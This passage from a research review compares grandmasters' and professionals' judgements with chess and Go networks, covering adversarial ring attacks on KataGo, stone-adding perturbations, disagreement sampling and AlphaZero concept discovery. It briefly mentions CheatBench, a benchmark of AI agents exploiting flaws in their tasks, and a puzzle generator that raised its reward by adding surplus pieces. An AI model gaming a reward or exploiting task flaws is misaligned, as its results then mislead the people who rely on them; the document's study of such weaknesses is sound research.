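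The researchers then altered the activations to weaken this late preference for safety. The best setting, applied just before the last layer, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the main collection. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Similar changes in random directions helped much less, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the network. This is good evidence that something close to Stockfish's measure of safety affects which moves the network chooses.

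The forgotten puzzles are weaker evidence about the value function. In 97.0% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the safer move that its move output favored. An expert who approved of the sacrifice would therefore disagree with the network's choice of move but usually agree with its ranking of the two positions.

The puzzles are also unusual by design, since most have a forcing solution that a cautious player might miss. The causal tests used a single network, and Stockfish's terms again serve as proxies for human ideas. It is unknown whether grandmasters become more cautious in the same positions.

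### A material counter and a test it cannot pass

Six invented positions show how well a judge can evaluate a position by counting material. The expert in this example adds a pawn to White's score if only Black's king is exposed and subtracts one if only White's is.

| Position | White's lead in material | Exposed king | Expert's score for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | Neither | +5 |
| B | +3 | Black's | +4 |
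| C | 0 | Black's | +1 |
| D | 0 | White's | −1 |
| E | −3 | White's | −4 |
| F | −5 | Neither | −5 |

The six positions form 15 pairs. A judge who looks only at material agrees with the expert on the order of 14 pairs and rates the positions in the other pair, C and D, equal. This gives a Kendall's tau of 14/15, or 0.93. A probe for the expert's score would reach an r² of 0.96 using material alone. Material also predicts king safety a little in this sample, with an r² of 0.13, because in B and E the side with more material also has the safer king. Only the comparison between C and D shows that the judge ignores king safety.

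Large samples from ordinary games have the same weakness, because easy positions with unequal material can produce most of the agreement. McGrath and colleagues' data could be used to check this by training and scoring the probes again on only those positions in which both sides have the same pieces. The r² would probably fall anyway because the scores would vary less, so the untrained network would have to be scored on the same positions to give a new baseline. If the probe for king safety still did clearly better than that baseline, material could not be the reason.

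Matched pairs would test the value output itself. The two positions in each pair would have the same pieces on both sides and the same player to move, but experts would prefer one because of king safety. Neither position should contain a pending capture, which can greatly distort a comparison, as it did in the positions with a capturable queen. The network would agree with the experts on a pair if its raw value, from White's point of view, was higher for the position they think better for White. An evaluation based only on material would rate both positions equally, so guessing between them would be right in about half the pairs. With 200 pairs from different games, the standard error of that 50% is 3.5 percentage points, so a network that agreed with the experts on 60% would almost certainly be using more than material.

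The network might still be responding to poorly placed pieces, which often accompany an exposed king, rather than to king safety. Researchers could test this by also matching the pairs on mobility, or by checking whether the agreement holds when mobility favours the position with the exposed king.

A variation would give the side with the safer king a pawn less, then a knight less, and so on. The point at which the network's preference switches indicates how much material a safe king is worth in its evaluation. Asking the experts about the same pairs gives their valuation. A network and a grandmaster could both take king safety into account and still disagree about many positions because one values it at half a pawn and the other at two pawns.

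Researchers could test whether the value output depends on the network's own representation of king safety by adapting the intervention from the Leela study. They would shift the activations in the direction that the king-safety probe reads, record how much the raw value changes, and repeat this with random shifts of the same size. If shifts in the probe's direction changed the value no more than random ones did, the information the probe found would play no special part in the network's evaluation.

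## Go professionals and the positions networks misjudge

The best-known comparison between professionals' judgement and a network's comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Professionals commented on the games live, and DeepMind published some of AlphaGo's win estimates. Researchers have since found positions that strong Go programs misjudge badly but most human players would judge correctly.

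### AlphaGo's estimates and the commentators

The clearest example of AlphaGo misjudging a position comes from the fourth game, where Lee's move 78 impressed the commentators. According to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate dropped only at move 87. AlphaGo eventually resigned. The commentators recognised a strong move nine moves before AlphaGo's estimate fell, but their admiration for the move doesn't show that they thought Lee was ahead.

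In the second game, the program was right. Google DeepMind (2026) recalls that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The Future of Life Institute's *The human dethroning continues* reports that AlphaGo gave a confident estimate around the middle of the game, while the commentators were much less certain and even AlphaGo's own team was not very confident.

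The fifth game is a rare case of agreement. After move 26, AlphaGo, playing White, put its winning chance at 56%, according to *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the games. Nie Weiping, a famous Chinese professional, also concluded that the opening favoured White. He mentally removed four white stones and four corresponding black ones to make it easier to compare what the rest had achieved. But he already knew AlphaGo's judgement, so his opinion was not independent. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the rest of the game as close until the end, with commentators changing their minds about who was ahead.

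These are a few memorable moments from a single match, so they cannot show how often AlphaGo and the professionals agreed. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from the difference between counting points and estimating winning chances.

### Points and winning chances

A commentator who counts a lead of one or two points will call the game close, at whatever stage it occurs. The leader's winning chance, however, depends on how much the score can still change. Suppose that the final margin, after komi, is normally distributed around the current lead with standard deviation s. The leader's chance of winning is then

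P(win) = Φ(lead / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The following leads and spreads are invented.

| Lead in points | Standard deviation of the final margin | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 93% |

A lead of 1.5 points gives a winning chance of 56% early in the game and 93% near the end. A network that outputs 93% and a professional who calls the game close can therefore agree completely about the score. The last two rows show why a program that maximises its winning chance may give up points. It should choose a safe lead of three points over an uncertain lead of ten, even if a commentator considers the loss of seven points a mistake.

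KataGo forecasts the final score as well as the winner, so researchers can compare its score with an expert's count and its win probability with the expert's judgment of who is winning. If the scores match but the judgments differ, the disagreement is about how safe the lead is. If the network is wrong about which stones will survive, its score forecast will be wrong too.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found an extreme example. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled by ordinary human standards. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stray stones. Playing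 without search, KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games this way. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and forecast a win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

This is a weak example of misjudgement, because a professional looking at the board would probably have agreed with KataGo about who stood better. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that people normally remove hopeless stones before counting, and that KataGo would have won if this had been done. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass early, then trained a second adversary that exploits a real error in how KataGo judges stones.

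### Ring-shaped groups

In Go, a player captures a whole group of the opponent's connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The second adversary begins by placing a few stones that look dead. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so that KataGo's stones have enemy stones on both sides. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing some of the enclosing stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

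Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo's estimated winning chance passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began placing its bait at move 20 and started the outer enclosure at move 74. The ring was lost after move 189, but until then KataGo could have saved it with simple moves that the team's Go expert thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find.

In such games, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's own value estimate is less confident and changes much more gradually.

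| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network plays like a weak professional without search and, with 4,096 visits of search, far better than any human. The adversary plays at beginner level against people. A Go novice on the team beat it, and it ranked near the bottom on a public server after more than 2,300 games. The adversary's win rate against KataGo therefore measures one weakness in KataGo, not how often KataGo and a professional would disagree in ordinary games.

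More search helps KataGo, but not reliably. The team's expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a correct move in eight of them. But the adversary had learned to set deeper traps for stronger opponents. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

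### What human players saw

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

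As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it to analyse their games. Strong players can easily judge an endangered ring, but they had little reason to suspect that the program could not. The paper's account of what people would see rests mainly on one expert's analysis, and no panel of players rated the ring positions without knowing the result.

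The most useful evidence for comparing judgements comes from pairs of almost identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most a point and left the winner, the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Since the correct verdict is the same for both, at least one of those evaluations must be badly wrong. The previous section proposed similar pairs for king safety in chess, where changing only one thing is much harder.

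Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations for such pairs. The two boards produced similar activations in early layers, but at layer 26 a few groups of activations differed sharply across the whole board. This difference did not appear when they made a similar small change near a ring that was already broken. The network therefore processes intact rings differently from broken ones, even though it misjudges their safety.

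### Defences and the state of KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network when KataGo used 1,600 visits. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

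Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups.

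| Program under attack | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table win with rings. The figures do not show a trend, because the adversaries differed in training and the programs differed in how much search they used. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, reports for instance that with 65,536 visits the December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games to the same adversary.

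The defences did make some attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained from an earlier starting point, beat the arms-race program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer's losses suggest the convolutional design is not the main cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that always faces an opponent with the same habits may never have to learn to judge rings correctly.

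The December 2023 network had another weakness. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, expecting to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. It was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, Wu added examples of the gift attack and of the newer ring attack to the training data. The May 2024 network had received some of that training but still lost to another ring attack, as the table shows.

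KataGo's news page has since recorded version 1.16.0, in April 2025, and *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how AI agents exploit flaws in their tasks, used version 1.18.2 in September 2026. A new version of the program does not show that the network judges rings better. *CheatBench* does not test this weakness, because it limits its agents to eight moves per Go game, too few to build and surround a ring from scratch. Two searches found no published attack on a network newer than May 2024.

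Additional training protected KataGo against the original ring adversary, and a hand-written rule stopped the passing trick, but it is unknown whether a newly trained adversary could still beat the 2026 networks.

### Adding stones that change nothing

A ring attack takes a whole game to create a position that the network misjudges. Lan and colleagues instead took positions from existing games and looked for stones they could add without changing who was winning. A human player would ignore such stones, but some completely changed a network's answer.

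To check many positions automatically, they used the strongest version of KataGo available, searching 800 simulations, as an examiner. Let V be the examiner's estimated win probability, v the estimate of the network under test, s the original position and s′ the position with added stones. A successful attack on the value output had to satisfy

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15

|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

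The first condition is that the extra stones have little effect on the correct value. The second and third are that the tested network is roughly right about the original position and very wrong about the new one. For example, if the examiner gives 80% for both positions, the network could output 75% for the original and 20% for the new one. The examiner shares the networks' weaknesses, so the researchers also made it consider the best move from the original position when it evaluated the new one.

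They added either one stone or one of each color, always inside territory that one side already controlled, which made the examples easy for people to check. Even amateurs, who cannot reliably judge who leads in a complicated professional game, can usually tell that a stone deep inside settled territory has no effect. If the network's evaluation of the original board was right, it should not change.

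Three amateurs, ranging from a good club player to a strong amateur, examined 100 randomly selected examples. They quickly confirmed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90%, and accepted the other 10% after more thought and discussion. In a second test, on attacks that changed a network's chosen move, they saw the good move from the original position next to the bad one from the new position. They recognised every error made without search, but only 70% of the errors made with search, which were subtler. The players had considerable help in both tests, so the results show that they could verify the errors, but not that they would have judged the positions correctly by themselves.

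The method found at least one successful example against KataGo's raw network value in 99% of games by adding one stone, and in all games by adding two. When KataGo searched with 50 simulations, adding two stones was enough in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. A separate attack on KataGo's choice of move succeeded in 68%.

These percentages count games in which the attack succeeded on at least one position. A game had about 600,000 candidate positions on average. The value attack on KataGo tried an average of 6,152 candidates per game, so KataGo's evaluation was evidently stable under most of the changes. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, but its value output was less stable than Leela Zero's.

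Part of the effect arises because the networks' input includes recent moves, and the added stones appear as the latest ones. Wang and colleagues object that this history is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that their attacks on move choice often succeeded because the network relied too much on the last move. When they averaged its output over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack fell from 84% to 58%. A person who sees only the board can't be misled by the move history, so a fair comparison should give people and networks the same information.

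### Penrose's locked position and Plaskett's study

Chess also has positions that people can judge with a simple argument but engines misjudge. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose composed one in which Black has far more material but the position is completely locked. White can move back and forth forever, and Black cannot make progress. According to a 2017 chess column in Business Standard, every engine rates the position as winning for Black, yet an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws.

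Comparing only moves would therefore miss the disagreement. A player who sees that the position is locked knows that no continuation lets Black break through, and doesn't need to calculate each one. An engine evaluates the positions at the end of its search, where Black still has the extra pieces, so searching a little further produces the same wrong score.

Wang and colleagues built a Go position in which Black also has a simple winning plan. Black connects two groups whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connects any two that are still apart. A person can follow this rule to the end, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan is difficult for KataGo because it requires a long sequence of moves in which a single missed reply can ruin it. KataGo fails to carry out the winning plan, unlike the chess engine, which plays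 its position correctly despite misjudging it.

Plaskett's study is a different kind of problem because strong players struggled with it too. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it before the former world champion Mikhail Tal did so during a break in a park. White appears to be losing but wins by giving up more material and promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen.

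Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish 14 on the study. At a search depth of 30, it scored the position at −2.84 pawns, a clear advantage for Black, and the winning move was not among its top five. At depth 39, after 18 minutes on a laptop-class processor, the score was +3.99. They tested Leela Chess Zero on a corrected version in which White can force checkmate. After searching 60 million positions, it still scored the winning move at −5.60 pawns and chose another. Only 7.4% of its search had gone to that move. When the researchers played the winning move, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions.

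The study therefore offers little evidence that engines lack a human concept. The solution depends on an exact sequence that most of the grandmasters also missed, and their first impression may well have matched the engines'. Penrose's position is better evidence, because a person can see the draw from one general observation. But the column predates the neural network in Stockfish, so the result it reports may reflect a hand-written evaluation that counted material. Neither the column nor the 2021 study shows how the engines of 2026 would score these positions.

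### A missing concept or a failure on rare inputs

When a network that plays so well misjudges an easy position, it may lack a concept that people have, or it may have the concept but fail to apply it when the input is unusual. For rings, the relevant concept is that a group's safety depends on its liberties and eyes, whatever its shape.

If KataGo lacks this concept, it should misjudge rings of many sizes and in many places, and training on some rings should barely improve its judgement of others. If it has the concept but rare inputs interfere with it, irrelevant details such as the order of recent moves should affect its errors. It should also judge most similar positions correctly, and a modest amount of training on rings should improve its judgement of rings generally, including those it wasn't trained on.

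The results of the ring attacks are mostly consistent with the networks lacking a concept. The attacks work against several independently trained programs and two network designs, and the defended networks lost to new rings that people find no harder than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn. This may be too strong, since activations at layer 26 differ between intact and broken rings. The network could be detecting the ring and associating it with safety.

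Lan and colleagues' examples fit the rare-input explanation better. KataGo judged the original positions correctly, most candidate changes caused no error, and changing the order of the moves prevented some of the errors. A missing concept would not easily explain errors that disappear when the extra stone is moved by one point.

A concept could also be missing because rings seldom occur in self-play. The adversaries' success after defensive training does not show whether a concept is missing either. An adversary searches for the rings that its opponent misjudges most, so a network could judge 99% of rings correctly and still lose most of its games to an adversary that keeps producing the other 1%.

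A better test would train KataGo on rings of some sizes and locations, then measure its value output on randomly generated rings of other sizes and locations. It would pair each test board with one where the ring is broken but the correct evaluation is the same. If the errors disappeared as quickly on the new rings as on the familiar ones, the network would have learned something close to the human rule, rather than the list of exceptions it would have learned if they disappeared only on the familiar rings.

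## Choosing positions on which humans and networks differ

A random sample of game positions can show how often experts and networks disagree in ordinary games, which positions built to defeat KataGo cannot. But it will contain few disagreements to study, because most positions are either roughly balanced or clearly won, and competent judges agree about them. If an expert and a network differ greatly on 2% of positions, a random 500 will contain about ten such positions. If a deeper search supports the network's judgment in seven of those ten, the 95% interval for the network's share runs from 35% to 93%, so the expert could still be right more often.

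Researchers can collect more cases of disagreement by using a disagreement sample, a set of positions chosen because they expect humans and networks to rate them differently. Such a sample overstates how often the two disagree, but researchers can correct for this if they know how likely each position was to be chosen.

### Controversial stimuli

Vision researchers have had the same problem. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) asked which of several image-recognition networks responds most like a person. Ordinary pictures were little help, because networks that are nearly always right mostly give the same answers, even if their methods are very different. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better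 equipment.

They therefore made images on which two networks give confident and incompatible answers. For networks A and B and categories a and b, an image has the score

c = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a. The score is high only if A is confident of a and rejects b while B does the reverse. An optimiser starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score, with 0.75 as the standard for a sufficiently controversial image. A person who looks at the result cannot agree with both networks, so any answer counts against at least one of them.

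In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. A model that learns what each digit looks like predicted their ratings best over the whole set. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than standard classifiers, which learn only to tell the digits apart. In a second experiment, with small photographs, the best model for the whole set was also different from the best model for the natural pictures. The choice of test items can therefore change which model seems most human. In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

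Grandmasters can't rate a million board-game positions to find the ones where they disagree with a network, so researchers have to select positions using a program that predicts human judgement. Experts then rate only the selected positions. If their ratings match the program's predictions, the disagreement with the network is real, but if they match the network's evaluations, the program predicted human judgement wrongly.

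The score also needs adapting, because position evaluations are a matter of degree. Let A be White's expected score according to the network and B the stand-in's estimate of the same score. When the network favors White, the closest equivalent of the formula is min(A, 1 − B). A position with A = 0.70 and B = 0.35 gets 0.65, while one with A = 0.95 and B = 0.50 gets 0.50, although A and B are further apart. The minimum picks out positions where the two evaluations favor different sides. The difference |A − B| also picks out positions that are winning by one evaluation and equal by the other, which chess annotators would consider just as serious a disagreement.

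Golan and colleagues favour synthetic images because these test how a model handles input unlike anything in its training. Invented board positions could do the same, but they don't come from real games, so the disagreement rate among them doesn't show how often experts and networks disagree in play. Researchers need to screen positions from actual games to estimate that.

### From a selected sample to an overall rate

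Suppose researchers screen a large collection of game positions and flag the 5% with the highest predicted disagreement. They draw 250 positions at random from the flagged group and 250 from the rest, mix them, and have experts rate all 500 without knowing which were flagged. Large disagreements occur at the following invented rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 5% | 95% |
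| Positions rated | 250 | 250 |
| Rate of large disagreement | 30% | 0.5% |
| Expected number of cases | 75 | 1.25 |
| Contribution to the overall rate | 1.5 points | 0.475 points |

The sample contains about 76 large disagreements, a raw rate of 15%. This figure depends on how many positions the researchers chose to take from each group and describes nothing else. To estimate the rate in the collection, they weight each group by its share:

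0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.975%

A random sample of 500 positions would have contained about ten cases, so screening finds nearly eight times as many for the same amount of expert work. If the network were right in 53 of the 75 flagged cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it got right would be about 60% to 81%.

The precision of the overall rate estimate improves much less. Its standard error is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for a random sample of 500. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, in which each sampled position represents 19 times as many positions in the collection as a flagged one. There is a 29% chance that the 250 unflagged positions include no large disagreement. The estimate would then be 1.5%, but the true rate in that group could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, which would make the overall rate 2.6%.

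Taking about 127 flagged and 373 unflagged positions would give the smallest standard error, 0.40 points, but would halve the number of disagreements available for study. An equal split is therefore reasonable if the aim is to learn who is right and why. Some unflagged positions are still needed, because they are the only evidence of what the screen misses, which in this example is 24% of the large disagreements.

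Other statistics need the same weights. Without them, the correlation between experts and network across the 500 positions would be too low, because positions on which they differ make up a far larger share of the sample than of the collection. Gomboc and colleagues' stratified sample would also need weighting for its tau to apply to the whole *Chess Informant* collection.

### Regression to the mean

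If a researcher who already has expert ratings skips the screen and keeps the positions where rating and network value differ most, the gaps will shrink when experts rate those positions again. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs because ratings contain chance error, and the widest gaps are disproportionately those in which the error moved the rating away from the network's value.

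Suppose the true gaps on the seven-symbol scale have a standard deviation of 0.6 steps, and one expert's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The observed gaps have a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1. If both parts follow a normal distribution around zero, only 36% of an observed gap is real on average. The 5% of positions with the widest gaps, in either direction, would show an average gap of 2.3 steps, but the average true gap in the same direction would be only 0.84. Even if expert and network never truly differed, the 5% of positions with the widest gaps would still show an average gap of 1.9 steps.

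A second panel of experts, who had no part in the selection, should rate the chosen positions. Their errors are unrelated to the first panel's, so their ratings give an unbiased estimate of the gaps. The first panel's ratings should be used only to choose positions. A larger first panel makes that choice more accurate. With 16 experts instead of one, the variance of the error in their average rating falls from 0.64 to 0.04, and on average 90% of an observed gap is real.

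A second panel does not correct for the network's peculiarities. The network gives a position the same raw value every time, but a network trained from a different random start might give a different value, and the selection favours positions where this network's peculiarities are large. This doesn't matter if the claim is about this one network, but a claim about self-play networks in general would require checking the chosen positions with a second, separately trained network.

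Chance error also distorts the count in the two-stage design. If a large disagreement means a gap of at least two steps, and a single expert's error again has a standard deviation of 0.8, error alone will produce a large disagreement in 1.2% of positions with no true gap. That is more than twice the 0.5% assumed for the unflagged group. Averaging the ratings of four experts halves the standard deviation and makes such false cases very rare. At about 7.5 seconds per position, the pace of Chassy and colleagues' experiment, each expert would need only about an hour to rate 500 positions.

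### Possible screens

A poor screen wastes the experts' time on uncontroversial positions and leaves more of the disagreements in the unflagged group, where they are harder to find, but it does not bias the overall rate if the weights are correct. The kind of screen also determines which disagreements make up most of the sample.

The most direct way to find these positions is to compare a self-play network with one trained on human games. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) lists Maia, Maia-2 and the more recent Maia4All as models of human decisions. But a value output trained on human results may favour White only because Black's defence is hard to find. A grandmaster who sees the defence may well agree with the self-play network that the position is equal.

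A stand-in that learned from experts' opinions would avoid this. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* recommends fitting networks to human behaviour because they need few assumptions about how people think and can detect patterns that a hand-built model lacks. But they need plenty of data. Chassy and colleagues' experiment produced 3,528 ratings but covered only 56 positions. The *Chess Informant* collection is large enough, once researchers have balanced it for the side to move, but a network trained on it would predict judgements made with unlimited time, so it would be a poor stand-in for first impressions.

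Two networks can also share a mistake. Golan and colleagues point out that an image fooling one model may fool the other in the same way, so it is not controversial between them. If a Go network trained on human games misjudged rings the way KataGo does, this screen would not flag positions containing them. Rings are so rare in normal play that a random sample of the unflagged positions would almost certainly miss them too. Positions that expose known weaknesses of this kind need their own group in the sample, with its own weight.

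A second family of screens compares a shallow search with a deep one. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to measure how counter-intuitive a puzzle's solution is. The shallow search approximates a player's first impression, and the deep search gives a more accurate evaluation. The paper's score combines several statistics from Stockfish and AlphaZero searches, with weights tuned on positions known to be counter-intuitive. The most important statistic is the critical depth, which is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution. Only 2.1% of Lichess's puzzles meet the paper's criterion.

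That 2.1% cannot be generalized to all game positions, because a position qualifies as a puzzle only if its best move gives much better winning chances than the second best. A sample of these puzzles would consist almost entirely of tactics that depend on a single move. It could show whether experts and a network overlook the same sacrifices, but not whether they value space or a safe king in the same way.

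A related screen needs only one program. It flags positions in which the move a network prefers before searching differs from the one it chooses afterwards. Two moves can lead to equally good positions, however, so a change of move does not always mean a change of evaluation. Comparing the network's raw value with its value after search detects changes of evaluation more directly.

Screens based on search also suit some comparisons better than others. A hidden sacrifice that misleads both a grandmaster with five seconds and a network with a single pass would be useful for studying shared errors. It would be a poor choice for studying how first impressions differ from raw values, because the two ratings would agree. The same screen should find many disagreements between five-second ratings and searched values.

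Feng and colleagues also trained a program to generate puzzles that meet the criterion, which raised its success rate from 0.22% to 2.5%. Without further rules, the program produced the same high-scoring puzzle repeatedly and learned to raise its score by adding pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight. The researchers had to reward only puzzles that differed from earlier ones and give no reward for boards with surplus pieces. Optimising positions for disagreement is likely to cause similar problems.

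### Extracting AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used another way of choosing positions to study what experts can learn from them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, then tested whether four grandmasters could learn them. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

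In their preprint, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero whose strengths differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions' move outputs ranked different moves highest, and report that 1,308 games supplied 3,974 such positions. This selection favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, and the researchers took late learning as a sign of complexity. They used neither human judgements nor predictions of human judgements to select the positions.

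The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* started from concepts that people had already named. Schut's team needed a method that works without names. If a plan explains why AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play, the researchers reasoned, some quantity inside the network should be higher along that line than along an inferior one. They looked for a list of weights v that satisfies

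v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations after t moves of the chosen and the inferior line. Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, so an optimiser picks the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. To make a meaningful result more likely, the researchers also added inferior lines that branch off a few moves later. They reversed the inequality for plans whose point is to prevent something, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

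To decide where in the network to search for concepts, the researchers compared its activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations for the same number from grandmaster games. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the move output, they varied in 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers concentrated their search on these two layers. Layers 20 and 21 are much smaller, and their sizes suggest that they lead to the value output. In these layers, the number of directions was almost the same for both sets of games. The concepts may therefore have more to do with how AlphaZero chooses moves than with how it evaluates positions.

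### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the resulting vectors were not useful because they described a single position or something players already know. The first filter tested whether another network could learn a vector's concept from examples. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions in which the same inequalities held. They chose as the student the latest saved version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the fully trained version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the fully trained version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

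Students trained on concept examples improved much more than students given the same kind of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of concept examples, a student reached a level on the concept's test positions that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. It also improved on random positions, so even carefully chosen examples taught it something general.

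The second filter measured novelty. The researchers took the main directions of variation in the activations for human games and, separately, for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from either source. If u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on are the human directions and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on are AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

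with the coefficients β and γ chosen to make each error as small as possible. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1% of those that remained. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the test of teachability and 17 or 18 survived both.

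This definition of novelty depends on the games people play. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use, or avoid because it is risky against a human opponent, could count as new. The researchers acknowledge that a newly found concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as long-term compensation for a sacrifice, and differ only in where it applies.

### Four grandmasters before and after

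The participants were four leading grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept. According to the preprint, they explained the thinking behind their moves, and a correct move with mistaken reasoning counted as wrong.

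| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, apparently because both scores were divided by 16. Performance rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12.

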